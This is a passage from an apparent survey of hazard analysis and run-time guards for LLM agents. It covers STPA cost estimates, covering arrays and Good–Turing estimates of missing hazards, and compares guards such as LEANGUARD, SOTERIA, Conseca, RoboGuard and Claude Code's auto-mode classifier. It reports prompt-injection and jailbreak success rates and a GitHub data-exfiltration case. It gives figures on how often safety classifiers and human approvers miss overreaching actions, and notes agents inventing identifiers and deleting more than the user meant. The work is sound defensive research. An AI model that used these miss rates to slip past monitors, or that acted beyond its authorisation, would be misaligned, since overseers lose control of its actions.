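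The measure is weak, however, because a program searched the text for keywords, which gave longer analyses more chances to match. With the weaker pair, rewriting the tool's description in 490 words instead of 66, without adding any components, raised the count from four to eight. Removing the constitution raised it from three to six. An earlier run had suggested that a stronger constitution finds more, but Tetteh and colleagues report that this did not replicate.

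The study measures the invention of hazards only indirectly. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as made-up citations, overconfidence and skipped types. Adding 21 of the principles to the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Specific instructions evidently help, whereas a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference. But the scores don't show how often a model invents hazards in ordinary use.

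Agreement between models is hard to interpret too. When the tool matched items by their identifiers, two models could appear to disagree completely because they named the same controller differently. Matching by shared words found some agreement, and matching by meaning raised measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed exactly 128 unsafe control actions in each of three runs of the self-analysis, but a consistent count doesn't show that the analysis is correct.

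An assessor of a machine-made analysis should check the entries marked "not applicable". In one run, DeepSeek V3 returned eight incomplete answers, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable" with a note in the log. Anyone who read only the verdicts could mistake a technical fault for a judgement that the action was safe. The assessor should also check whether the model that wrote the analysis also plans the agent's actions, because a model that leaves privacy out of its plans is unlikely to list privacy as a loss.

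### A test with held-out hazards

Recall becomes measurable if somebody knows the hazards and the analysts don't. Two recent studies come close to such a test. *AIR (2026)* describes a system that writes new rules after incidents. On 50 computer-use tasks, incidents fell from 8 in the first round to 1 and then 0. But every round used the same tasks, so the result mostly shows that the rules prevent repeats. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, took safety constraints from one part of their data and tested whether a model could use them to predict risks in the rest. Neither study starts from a hazard analysis, but a builder could combine the two ideas as follows:

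1. Collect the known hazards for one setting from incident reports, benchmarks such as CAPSafe and the records of similar systems. Put near-duplicates in one group, so that "knife on the table" and "scissors on the table" can't end up on different sides.
2. Choose half of the groups at random and give them to the analysts. Hide the rest.
3. Let the analysts carry out STPA and write the rules. They may add losses, variables and hazards of their own. Freeze the specification when they finish.
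4. For each hidden hazard, write a harmful plan and a harmless twin with the same actions in a context that makes them safe.
5. Count a hidden hazard as blocked only if the verifier rejects the harmful plan and accepts its twin.

The twins matter because a guard can score well on safety by blocking nearly every action. Zhao and colleagues gave an agent a guard that predicts the consequences of its actions, then inverted the predictions. The agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1 out of 100, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7.

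The test needs a fair number of hazards to give a precise estimate. If the specification blocks 12 of 20 hidden hazards, the estimated block rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Narrowing the interval to ten points either way takes roughly 100 hidden hazards, and so about 200 hazards in total.

To test whether the hazard analysis itself helps, a second team should write rules from the operator's ordinary policy, with the same half of the hazards and the same number of hours. Both specifications are then tested on the same hidden hazards, and the comparison counts only the hazards that one blocks and the other misses. Suppose the hazard-derived rules block 25 hazards that the policy-derived rules miss, and the policy-derived rules block 10 that the hazard-derived rules miss. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance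 about 2% of the time. Several teams should use each method, because with only one team per method, the difference might come from the teams rather than the methods.

A random split is a fairly easy test, because the hidden half resembles the half the analysts saw. A stricter test would hide a whole category. With DESPITE's tasks, for example, a team could derive rules from the tasks about injuries and test them on the tasks about social norms. The results would probably be much worse, since studying burns and cuts wouldn't lead an analyst to add a variable for consent.

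For each hazard the rules miss, the testers should record where the analysis first missed it, whether in the list of losses, the list of hazards, the variables, the verdict on a row or the formula. If most misses come from the formulas, better translation will help, but if most come from the list of losses, the team needs to consult different people. The overall score will probably still be too optimistic, because somebody had already thought of every hazard in the hidden half.

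## Estimating the cost of listing hazards in context

The obvious remedy for a specification that misses a hazard is to list more hazards and more of the circumstances in which they arise. How far designers can take this depends on how many cases someone has to judge and how often the agent meets unlisted circumstances.

### The size of a full table

Suppose an agent has m actions, and its designers describe the context with n variables, each either true or false. The variables have 2ⁿ combinations of values. For each action, analysts have to judge every combination for each of the four types of unsafe control action, so a full context table has

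m × 4 × 2ⁿ rows.

LEANGUARD's customer-service policies cover 43 tools. With ten context variables, the table has 43 × 4 × 1,024 = 176,128 rows. An analyst judging one row a minute would need about 2,900 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. Each additional variable doubles the number of rows, so 20 variables give about 180 million rows, which would take the same analyst about 1,500 years.

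Ten variables aren't many. The designers of a household robot could use them up by recording whether a child, an adult or a pet is in the room, whether an object is sharp, hot, fragile or poisonous, and whether the floor is wet, the stove is on and the drawer is shut.

The formula is only a rough guide. It counts some combinations that can't occur and some questions that make no sense, such as whether an instantaneous action stops too soon. It can also undercount, because a variable with three values triples the count instead of doubling it, and because the formula leaves out hazards that arise only from a sequence of actions.

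Generating the rows automatically saves engineers more time on typing than on judging the combinations. Thomas calls the remaining work trimming, but engineers have to consider a combination before they can delete it.

### Shorter tables and what they miss

Analysts can save a lot of work by ignoring variables that don't matter to an action. Thomas's table for opening train doors has three variables: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is at a platform. The table needs only five rows for their eight combinations, because the train's position doesn't matter while it is moving or during an emergency. If only four of ten variables matter for each of LEANGUARD's 43 tools, the table for those tools shrinks to 43 × 4 × 16 = 2,752 rows.

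Merging rows can hide a variable that matters. Thomas's table for *not* opening the doors has one row for when the train is stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency. It marks the state of the doorway as "doesn't matter" and the row as not hazardous. But that row includes the case in which the doors are closing on somebody, which another set of Thomas's tables marks as hazardous. Analysts could avoid such mistakes by judging every row first and merging only those with the same verdict, but that would save no work.

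Grouping similar actions also helps. Sankar and colleagues used a template of eight rules for 199 tools when they tested LEANGUARD on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on software agents. Each tool has a contract that lists its effects, such as reading a record or placing a trade, so a general rule can cover all of the tools, for example by requiring permission for every effect. Sorting the 43 customer-service tools into eight kinds would cut the full table to 32,768 rows. But grouping can miss a hazard that only one tool in a group has. An email to a colleague and a post on a public website both send data out, but a mistake in the post reaches far more people. Sankar and colleagues handled some differences between tools by adding checks to particular contracts, such as limits on balances and budgets.

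In a hierarchical analysis, analysts start with a coarse description and add detail only where they see a possible hazard. Judging the 43 tools on three broad variables takes 1,376 rows. If about a tenth of these, 138 rows, need the other seven variables, this adds 138 × 128 = 17,664 rows, for a total of 19,040. However, if analysts wrongly judge a coarse row harmless, they never check the detailed rows under it. For example, an analyst who decides that putting kitchen objects on a table is harmless will never reach the row that includes a knife and a child.

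Software testers have a more drastic method. A covering array is a set of rows in which every combination of values of any t variables appears at least once, as a tutorial from NIST (2019), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains. For pairs (t = 2) and ten yes-or-no variables, six rows are enough:

| Row | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
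| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11). With six rows for each action and type, 43 tools need only 1,032 rows.

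This method can miss any hazard that depends on three or more conditions. Suppose the robot is about to put something on a table, and let a mean that a child is in the home, b that the object is sharp, and c that an adult is waiting to take it. The dangerous case is a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, which is in none of the six rows. The analysts would consider a sharp object with a child in the home in only two rows, both with an adult waiting.

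Kuhn, Kacker and Lei warn in *Automated Combinatorial Test Methods* that covering pairs is not enough for mission-critical software. In a driving example from NIST (2023), sensors missed street signs, lane markings and even pedestrians because of a combination of rain, the car's angle and the direction of the sun. Covering every three-way combination of ten yes-or-no variables takes only 12 rows, or 2,064 for the 43 tools, so there is little reason to stop at pairs.

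A covering array works less well for writing rules than for testing software. A tester can run the software on each row to see whether it fails, but an analyst has to imagine the outcome, and a verdict on a row with ten values doesn't show which of them made it hazardous. Six rows also leave more than 99% of the 1,024 combinations unjudged. When one of those comes up, the verifier must either block the action, which stops a lot of harmless work, or use the verdict for a similar row, which may be wrong. Designers can get more from covering arrays by writing the rules first and using the arrays to check them. Someone who hasn't seen the rules judges the 12 rows for each action, and the designers compare those verdicts with the verifier's decisions.

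### Hours, rules and rejected drafts

Published estimates of the time it takes to write specifications cover only part of the work. He et al. spent a few hours on each of SOTERIA's three benchmarks, mostly reading the policy and checking a language model's drafts. This produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the retailer and 41 for the computer tasks in Toolathlon. Even for policies this short, they had to correct some formulas and add missing ones while auditing the results. The hours also cover only the translation of existing policies, not the earlier work of deciding, for example, what the airline's agents must not do.

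Varied work seems to need more rules per task. The retailer's specification has one formula for every three or four tasks, while Toolathlon's has almost one per task. The comparison is crude because the number of tasks depends on the benchmark's size. But designers can reuse a specification for every task in the same domain, so specifying each task takes less work when the tasks are alike.

LEANGUARD's customer-service policies have 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. The number of rules is a poor guide to the effort of writing them, since the retailer's 17 rules take 97 lines and the airline's 14 take 288. Sankar and colleagues don't report how long they spent on these rules or on the 199 tool contracts for DTap.

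Some tools are very hard to describe in a contract. On DTap, LEANGUARD stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do. Nearly half of them, 2,728, were general shell commands, which can start any program on a computer. Most of the others were financial trades or changes to telecom records. The formula for the number of rows counts a shell as one action, although an agent can use it to rename a file, erase a disk or send data to a stranger. Designers can replace the shell with separate tools for particular jobs, which makes the list of actions finite but removes much of the flexibility that made the shell useful.

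Language models can generate candidate hazards very cheaply. For DESPITE, Zhang and colleagues paid $0.011 in model fees for each task they accepted, or about $135 for the whole benchmark. Of the 33,728 tasks they generated, 46.0% failed automatic checks. People then reviewed the remaining 18,219 and rejected 32.6%. Reviewers rejected 55.1% of the tasks that came from a database of social norms, because it was often unclear whether a norm for people should apply to a robot.

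The $0.011 doesn't include the reviewers' time. If each review took three minutes and reviewers earned $20 an hour, reviewing would cost about $1.48 per accepted task, roughly 130 times as much as the model. These assumptions are illustrative, but even much faster reviews would cost far more than generating the tasks.

Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, applied the hazard analysis method STPA to a radiotherapy machine that adjusts its beam as the patient's tumour moves. They modelled 21 control actions and found 108 unsafe control actions and 595 scenarios that could cause them. They estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 person-hours for a similar analysis, mostly for the control structure and the scenarios. They don't consider their own timeline a good guide, because this was only their second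 STPA and they had to work around the hospital staff's limited availability.

The estimate is about 10 to 12 hours per control action. At that rate, 43 tools would take roughly 410 to 510 hours, and 199 tools about 1,900 to 2,400. A customer-service tool could take less time, since it may well be simpler than a decision about radiation treatment. But a full table would take longer, because the analysts identified an average of five unsafe control actions per control action and didn't judge every combination of context variables.

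The team also examined only 61 of the 595 scenarios in detail. The hospital staff chose the ones they found most interesting, meaning those that existing checks didn't cover, that were new to this machine, or that were hard to prevent. Existing procedures already dealt with many of the others. But the staff didn't rank scenarios by severity or likelihood, so they could have passed over one that was familiar but deadly.

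Hindmarsh and colleagues recommend limiting the losses to outcomes that are unacceptable, not just undesirable. Their own list of hazards included mental distress, so they had to consider even minor mistakes that might upset somebody. This advice saves time, but a designer of household robots who followed it might leave out embarrassment and small invasions of privacy. Language models already tend to miss harms of this kind when they plan.

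Other studies suggest that spending more time does reveal more hazards. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students tried three methods. Those using STPA took 22 minutes longer on average than those using FMEA and scored 12% higher on the study's measure of effectiveness. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends STPA to the development of machine-learning components. The extended version found more hazards than ordinary STPA but was more complex and took longer.

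### Estimating how many hazards are missing

A builder can't tell from any of these figures when the list is long enough. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes that analysts find with the hazards that people report over a system's lifetime. A builder can get an earlier estimate by running the agent on realistic tasks, having people label the hazards, and counting how many appear exactly once.

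The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. If n₁ hazards appear exactly once in N episodes, the chance that the next episode brings a hazard nobody has seen is approximately

n₁ / N.

For example, if 30 hazards appear exactly once in 2,000 episodes, about 30/2,000 = 1.5% of further episodes should contain a new one. If no episode contains two of these 30 hazards, exactly 30 of the 2,000 episodes contain a hazard that is absent from the other 1,999. The estimate assumes that future episodes will contain new hazards at the same rate.

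A builder who has already done a hazard analysis should count only the hazards missing from it. If the analysts had listed 18 of the 30 hazards before the trial, 12 remain, and the estimate falls to 0.6%.

With 30 single sightings in 2,000 episodes, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about half to three quarters of a percentage point either way, depending on how many hazards appeared twice. The estimate also depends on how the labellers group hazards. If they count "knife on the table" and "scissors on the table" separately, they will have more single sightings and a higher estimate than if they combine them. The estimate does not measure how severe the missing hazards are.

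Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, addressed how quickly a list of hazards improves in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Developers often test a vehicle on the road, fix each surprise and continue until the surprises stop. Koopman argues that this works only if there are fairly few kinds of surprise. If surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a large share of the risk comes from a huge number of very rare events, developers can keep fixing them without making the vehicle much safer.

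Two invented cases show the difference. Both are likely to produce about 30 single sightings in the first 2,000 episodes:

| | Few hazards | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 82 | 15,000 |
| Chance of each one per episode | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Hazards seen exactly twice in 2,000 episodes | about 15 | almost certainly none |
| Chance of a new hazard after 2,000 episodes | 1.5% | 1.5% |
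| Chance of a new hazard after another 10,000 episodes | 0.01% | 1.48% |

In the heavy-tailed case, the designers would find about 150 more hazards during the extra 10,000 episodes and write rules for all of them, yet surprises would be almost as frequent as before. If early testing finds many hazards once and hardly any twice, more testing of the same kind will probably not help much. Real agents are likely to have a mixture of common and rare hazards, so the list may improve quickly at first and then hardly at all.

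ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, has a formal category for the missing hazards. The standard covers hazards that arise without any component failing, such as when a camera works as designed but can't recognise an unusual object. It sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous, and its "unknown unsafe" category is for hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet. Developers try to find these through analysis and varied testing, and they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

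The builder of an agent's verifier could likewise report an estimate for unlisted hazards alongside the proof about the listed ones. This estimate would be harder to defend than one for a car, because a car has only a few basic actions, such as steering and braking, and roads change slowly enough that last year's driving is still informative.

### Changes after the analysis

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that future episodes come from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones. An open-ended agent breaks this assumption whenever it gets a new kind of task, tool, user or place to work. If labellers can check 100 episodes a day, they need 20 days to check 2,000. If the agent gets a new tool every week, most of those episodes would be out of date by the time the labellers finished.

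A builder can test the assumption by splitting the record in half. If the first 1,000 episodes contain 20 hazards seen exactly once, the second 1,000 should contain at most about 20 new ones, allowing for chance. If they contain 60 new ones, the setting has probably changed, and the builder should not use the combined record to predict the next month.

The table of hazards also becomes outdated. With ten variables, adding a tool to the existing 43 creates 4,096 new rows. If the tool also brings two new variables, the total rises from 176,128 to 44 × 4 × 4,096 = 720,896. Analysts also need to recheck the old verdicts, which they reached without considering the new variables. A new person in the home can make rechecking necessary too. Leaving a bag on the floor might be fine until someone who uses a walking frame moves in.

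Adding a tool can make an existing one dangerous. Doshi and colleagues cite a case in which an attacker's instructions led an agent to read private files on GitHub, a service for sharing code, and then publish their contents. Reading the files would not have leaked them if the agent had been unable to publish or send data elsewhere. Analysts who approved the reading tool before the agent could publish would have had no reason to consider this combination. The Model Context Protocol makes it easy to add tools, and Doshi and colleagues note that some people expect agents to discover tools for themselves. In that case, nobody could complete the table before the agent started work, because nobody would know which actions to list.

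Hospitals can update their analyses more slowly. Hindmarsh and colleagues found no published guidelines on how often to do this and suggest checking the control structure once a year. When something changes, only the connected parts of the analysis need revision. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, a team of seven began their analysis before their hospital had treated anyone with a new machine and added what they learned through the first year. This worked for a single machine with trained operators, but few households or small businesses could keep seven specialists working on an agent's hazards for a year.

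### Narrow agents and general ones

Doshi and colleagues respond to this problem by recommending agents for specific tasks. They argue that a general agent's scope makes precise safety requirements hard to state, whereas a narrow agent is easier to secure and can still do useful office work, such as rescheduling meetings. They accept that stronger guarantees may make an agent less autonomous and less useful, and they would consider not using an agent at all where the stakes are very high.

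Listing hazards in context takes far more rows when one agent serves several businesses. LEANGUARD's 43 customer-service tools belong to a retailer, an airline and a telecom company. If each business needs six context variables of its own, three separate agents need 43 × 4 × 64 = 11,008 rows in total. One agent serving all three has 18 variables and needs about 45 million rows. Most of the added rows would be harmless, since a flight's status rarely affects a shoe return. But some of the worst surprises come from combinations across domains, as when a medical appointment affects a work meeting, so analysts can't simply skip the added rows.

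The time spent on the analysis is also easier to justify for a narrow agent. If the agent handles 1,000 similar requests a day, a 250-hour analysis works out to less than three seconds of an analyst's time per request over the first year. A general agent may receive a kind of request that it will never see again, and nobody will spend 250 hours analysing one request.

However, restricting an agent can make it much less useful if its tasks require the blocked actions. In the DTap experiment, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read data but not change anything. Excluding the medical domain, where the set-up also blocked patient registration, success on harmless tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 59.9% to 2.5%. Success on harmless telecom tasks stayed at about 75% because they rarely required changes, but in travel, finance and law it fell to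 zero.

Dividing the work among narrow agents doesn't necessarily remove the hazards that cross domains. Someone planning a trip may want one agent to check the calendar, compare flights, book a hotel and tell colleagues. If four narrow agents split these tasks, they have to exchange information, and the reason for the trip can leak through their messages. The person could carry the information between them instead, but would lose much of the convenience. The three separate tables are enough only if the designers also control what passes between the agents.

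Even a narrow agent can have surprising hazards. The calendar agent that revealed a medical appointment had only three tools. Its scope was small enough for a few people to consider who might be affected and what could go wrong, but they still had to think of privacy.

Narrow agents therefore make the most sense for repetitive work with serious or irreversible consequences, such as paying invoices or changing medical records. General agents are more valuable for varied tasks that cross several domains, and their mistakes are easier to tolerate when a person can check or undo them. A company could use a general agent for research and drafts and leave payments to a narrow one. The general agent would still need limits on the data it can read and send, since nobody can undo a leak.

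## Guarding against hazards nobody listed

The list of hazards for an open-ended agent will always be incomplete, so its designer also needs guards that work against hazards nobody anticipated. Each of these guards relies on something other than a rule written for the specific hazard.

| Guard | What takes the place of the missing rule | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Deny by default | A list of permitted actions | Narrow agents that mostly read data |
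| Rules written for the situation | A model's idea of what the task and surroundings require | Varied tasks with trustworthy information about the context |
| Model judge | A model's opinion of each action | Frequent actions where an occasional miss is tolerable |
| Human confirmation | A person's opinion | Rare, serious decisions that the person has time to consider |
| Side-effect penalty | A general measure of change | Small environments with a good model |
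| Undo | Time to notice the harm and repair it | Files, databases and drafts |
| Learning from corrections | A tester's explanation of a mistake | Repetitive work that people can test before release |

### Deny by default

LEANGUARD denies actions by default, and Sankar and colleagues' read-only experiment on DTap shows how much protection this can give. The results below cover all seven domains, including the medical one. In a direct attack, the attacker instructs the agent, while in an indirect attack, the attacker puts the instructions in material that the agent reads.

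| | No guard | LEANGUARD, read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, the guard cut the success of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4% with almost no effect on harmless tasks. Most real agents have to make changes, and Sankar and colleagues note that a policy permitting ordinary changes would protect less well. The guard also does little to stop harmful replies. In customer service and travel, attacks seeking such replies still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded episodes, compared with 41.0% without a guard.

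A permission list handles unknown actions well because only listed actions can run. If somebody connects a tool that posts to a public website, the agent can't use it until a designer adds it to the list, even if nobody has considered what could go wrong.

A list of permitted actions does not prevent harm from known actions in unknown contexts. "Place the knife on the table" is on the robot's list because the robot has to lay the table for dinner. If the specification has no variable for a child's presence, the action is permitted whether or not a child is there.

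Software agents have the same problem with their users' intentions. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, give the example of deleting email, which may be right when the user wants to clear out rubbish and wrong in another task. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) points out that developers who write fixed rules have to anticipate all these intentions.

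### The verifier tax

An agent's response to refusals matters more when the designer denies more actions. Under LEANGUARD, agents that received a refusal without an explanation later completed only 5.5% of the denied actions by meeting the missing requirement. Adding an explanation raised this to 9.1%.

Dantas and colleagues call the loss of useful work the verifier tax and consider it the most consequential finding in their survey, though they note that it rests on one study. That study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), ran 2,970 episodes of airline and retail customer service with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the guarded versions, the same model also acted as the verifier and sent back any action it judged to break the rules. It intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke policy, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks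 both correctly and without a violation.

The verifier didn't cause these low figures. Across the four combinations of model and domain, safe completion rates were between 0.0% and 2.6% without it, and between 0.0% and 4.7% with a verifier given the company's policy. The verifier's measurable drawback was that guarded agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

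Many violations involved invented identifiers. In one episode, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to share personal details. The unguarded agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted these and gave it access to an account. Sah and colleagues attribute over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations to invented identifiers, so the 94% interception rate probably excludes many of them. A verifier that only reads text cannot reliably determine where an identifier came from. Sah and colleagues propose a deterministic check that every identifier appeared in an earlier tool result. SOTERIA's formulas on the origin of refund amounts are similar checks.

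SOTERIA also best shows that a guard can block an action without leaving the agent unable to continue, because a blocked agent can return to a plan that the system has already checked. He and colleagues compared SOTERIA with three other guards and with no guard, on tasks that included a later version of the same customer-service benchmark. On average, SOTERIA completed 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation as the best alternative. On the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 52% without a violation when it had no guard, 56% with the best of the other guards and 88% with SOTERIA. The models in this study are much stronger than the two that Sah and colleagues used, which explains some of the difference between the studies' results.

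He and colleagues also added SOTERIA's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 32% |
| Plan verified before use | 46% | 32% |
| Plan built from verified sub-plans | 50% | 38% |
| Run-time monitor added | 60% | 62% |

Verifying the plan in advance helped little by itself, and adding the monitor helped most. No configuration used the monitor without a plan, so the table doesn't show how much the agents relied on the plan after a refusal.

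Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *Mentor*. Their shield, MENTOR, blocks a call and names a permitted next step. If an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR returns the rule and the distance check to run first. They compared it with AgentSpec, which only blocks calls, using rules from the same translation process for both. The model Gemma 4 succeeded in all five attempts on 16% of retail tasks without a guard, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with MENTOR.

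SOTERIA makes a new plan after each message from the customer, which raised the cost of an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it excludes settings where the agent has to converse with people. Both systems also guide agents along paths that the written rules allow, and such a path can still contain a hazard that nobody listed.

### Rules written for the situation

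A designer can have a language model write rules once the context is known, instead of trying to anticipate every context. Ordinary software then enforces the rules. Tsai and Bagdasarian built a system called Conseca that does this for each task a user gives a computer agent.

Suppose Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The model reads the request, the tools' documentation and information the developer trusts, such as folder names and colleagues' addresses. It then writes a policy that lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject, and forbids it to delete anything. It also gives a reason for each rule, which a person can review. The model never reads the emails, so an attacker can't use one to change the policy.

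Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks, with five trials of each:

| Policy | Average tasks completed | Blocked the inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

In the forwarding test, an employee's email asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems. The unguarded agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This result is promising, but it comes from a single attack and a small set of invented tasks, so it doesn't provide a reliable miss rate.

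Keeping the emails away from the model is also a drawback when the user says "do what my manager's email asks", because the model must write the rules without knowing what the email says. The rules can also be crude. For example, Alice's policy permits a harmful email with "urgent" in the subject and blocks a harmless one without it.

RoboGuard applies the same idea to robots. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave it three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. A language model uses these rules and a map of the people, objects and places around the robot to write temporal logic formulas. If the map contains a person, the model might write G ¬goto(person_1), meaning "never go to this person". A second program converts the formulas into an automaton and checks the planner's proposal.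 If the proposal breaks a formula, the program replaces the proposal with one that follows the rules.

In simulation, an automated attack got an unguarded robot to carry out 92.3% of harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, and the robot still completed every safe task. In trials with a real robot, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of the same kind of attack from 100% to 0%. But all seven types of harmful behaviour were plainly malicious, so the tests don't show how RoboGuard would handle an innocent request to put a knife down.

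Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always returns a plan that is safe according to the generated formulas. Whether those formulas describe safety now depends on the model that writes them. When they stopped the model from reasoning step by step, attack success in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and it reached 25.7% when they also made the model's output more random. In one example without reasoning, the model's formulas left out the rule about approaching a person and banned the robot from a doorway altogether.

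Even the version with reasoning wrote a formula that doesn't match its explanation. The model reasoned that the robot must leave the doorway immediately, but wrote

G(goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1)),

which only requires the robot to leave eventually. A robot that blocks the doorway for an hour still satisfies it.

General rules can cover hazards that nobody listed. A model that knows about the knife, the table and the child could derive a suitable rule from "don't physically harm anyone". But it has to notice the danger, which DESPITE found planners often fail to do, and its map of the surroundings has to be accurate. In one real trial, the map contained no person, so RoboGuard had no rule against hitting one. It wrote the rule only once the robot detected somebody, which would not protect a child who never appears on camera.

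### Model judges

A model judge evaluates each action without formulas. One of the best documented is in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask its user before every file change or command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that in auto mode, introduced in March 2026, a classifier checks tool calls for destructive actions, such as mass file deletion, before they run. According to Samsen Knowledge, the classifier sees the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's reasoning, which prevents the agent from persuading it to approve an action.

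The classifier can apply a broad instruction such as "don't weaken security" to a command that no designer anticipated. But it will sometimes be wrong. It works in two stages, a quick check of every reviewed call and a slower one of the calls that the first stage flags. gu-log (2026) reproduces Anthropic's results:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
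| Misses on 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most false alarms, but it also released some dangerous actions that the first had caught. With only 52 real examples, the 17% miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%.

Even the low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct alarms. If 100 of 100,000 calls are dangerous, a judge with these rates blocks 83 of them and about 400 harmless calls.

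Unclear permission is much harder for the judge. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left unclear how much the user had authorised. The system let through 115 of 142 actions that went too far (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%), according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. This is partly because auto mode doesn't send edits of project files to the classifier. But even among the types of action it does review, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far.

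These rates don't contradict Anthropic's, because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases. But those are the relevant cases for a designer worried about unlisted hazards. An agent that deletes a few more files than the user had in mind breaks no explicit instruction, so the judge has to infer which deletions the user would have allowed.

### Human confirmation

Asking a person to confirm an action can catch unlisted hazards, because the person may know things that no sensor records, such as that a grandchild is about to arrive. This only helps if the person thinks about the question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see many requests stop reading them closely.

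Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. This proves little alone, because most of the requests are probably harmless. In a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, according to Hyrax, people caught 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). People stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the decline during a session fits the usual pattern of habituation.

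Asking a person about every action the judge approves would therefore add little. If the judge's and the person's errors were independent, about 9.5% of dangerous commands (0.11 × 0.864) would pass both, compared with 11% for the judge alone.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. Some of these rejections must be about quality rather than danger, but they suggest that people consider a whole plan more carefully than a single command. A designer can therefore have the agent ask rarely, before it starts, and state the assumptions that matter. A parent has a better chance to object to "I will leave the knife on the table. Is anyone else at home?" than to "Allow PLACE_ON?" Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic warns against simply replacing a person's careful review with auto mode where critical infrastructure is at stake.

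### Penalties for side effects

Before language-model agents, researchers tried to make agents avoid unlisted harm by discouraging unnecessary change of any kind. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it makes states harder to reach. If s is the current state, b is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, and R(s, x) measures between 0 and 1 how easily the agent can get from s to x, the penalty is

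d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0),

where the sum runs over all states S.

Suppose a robot can be on the left or right of a room and a vase can be whole or broken, which gives four states. The robot can reach all four before it breaks the vase, but only the two with a broken vase afterwards. If R is 1 for a reachable state and 0 for any other, then without anyone writing a rule about vases, the penalty is ¼ × (1 + 1) = 0.5 for breaking the vase and 0 for crossing the room.

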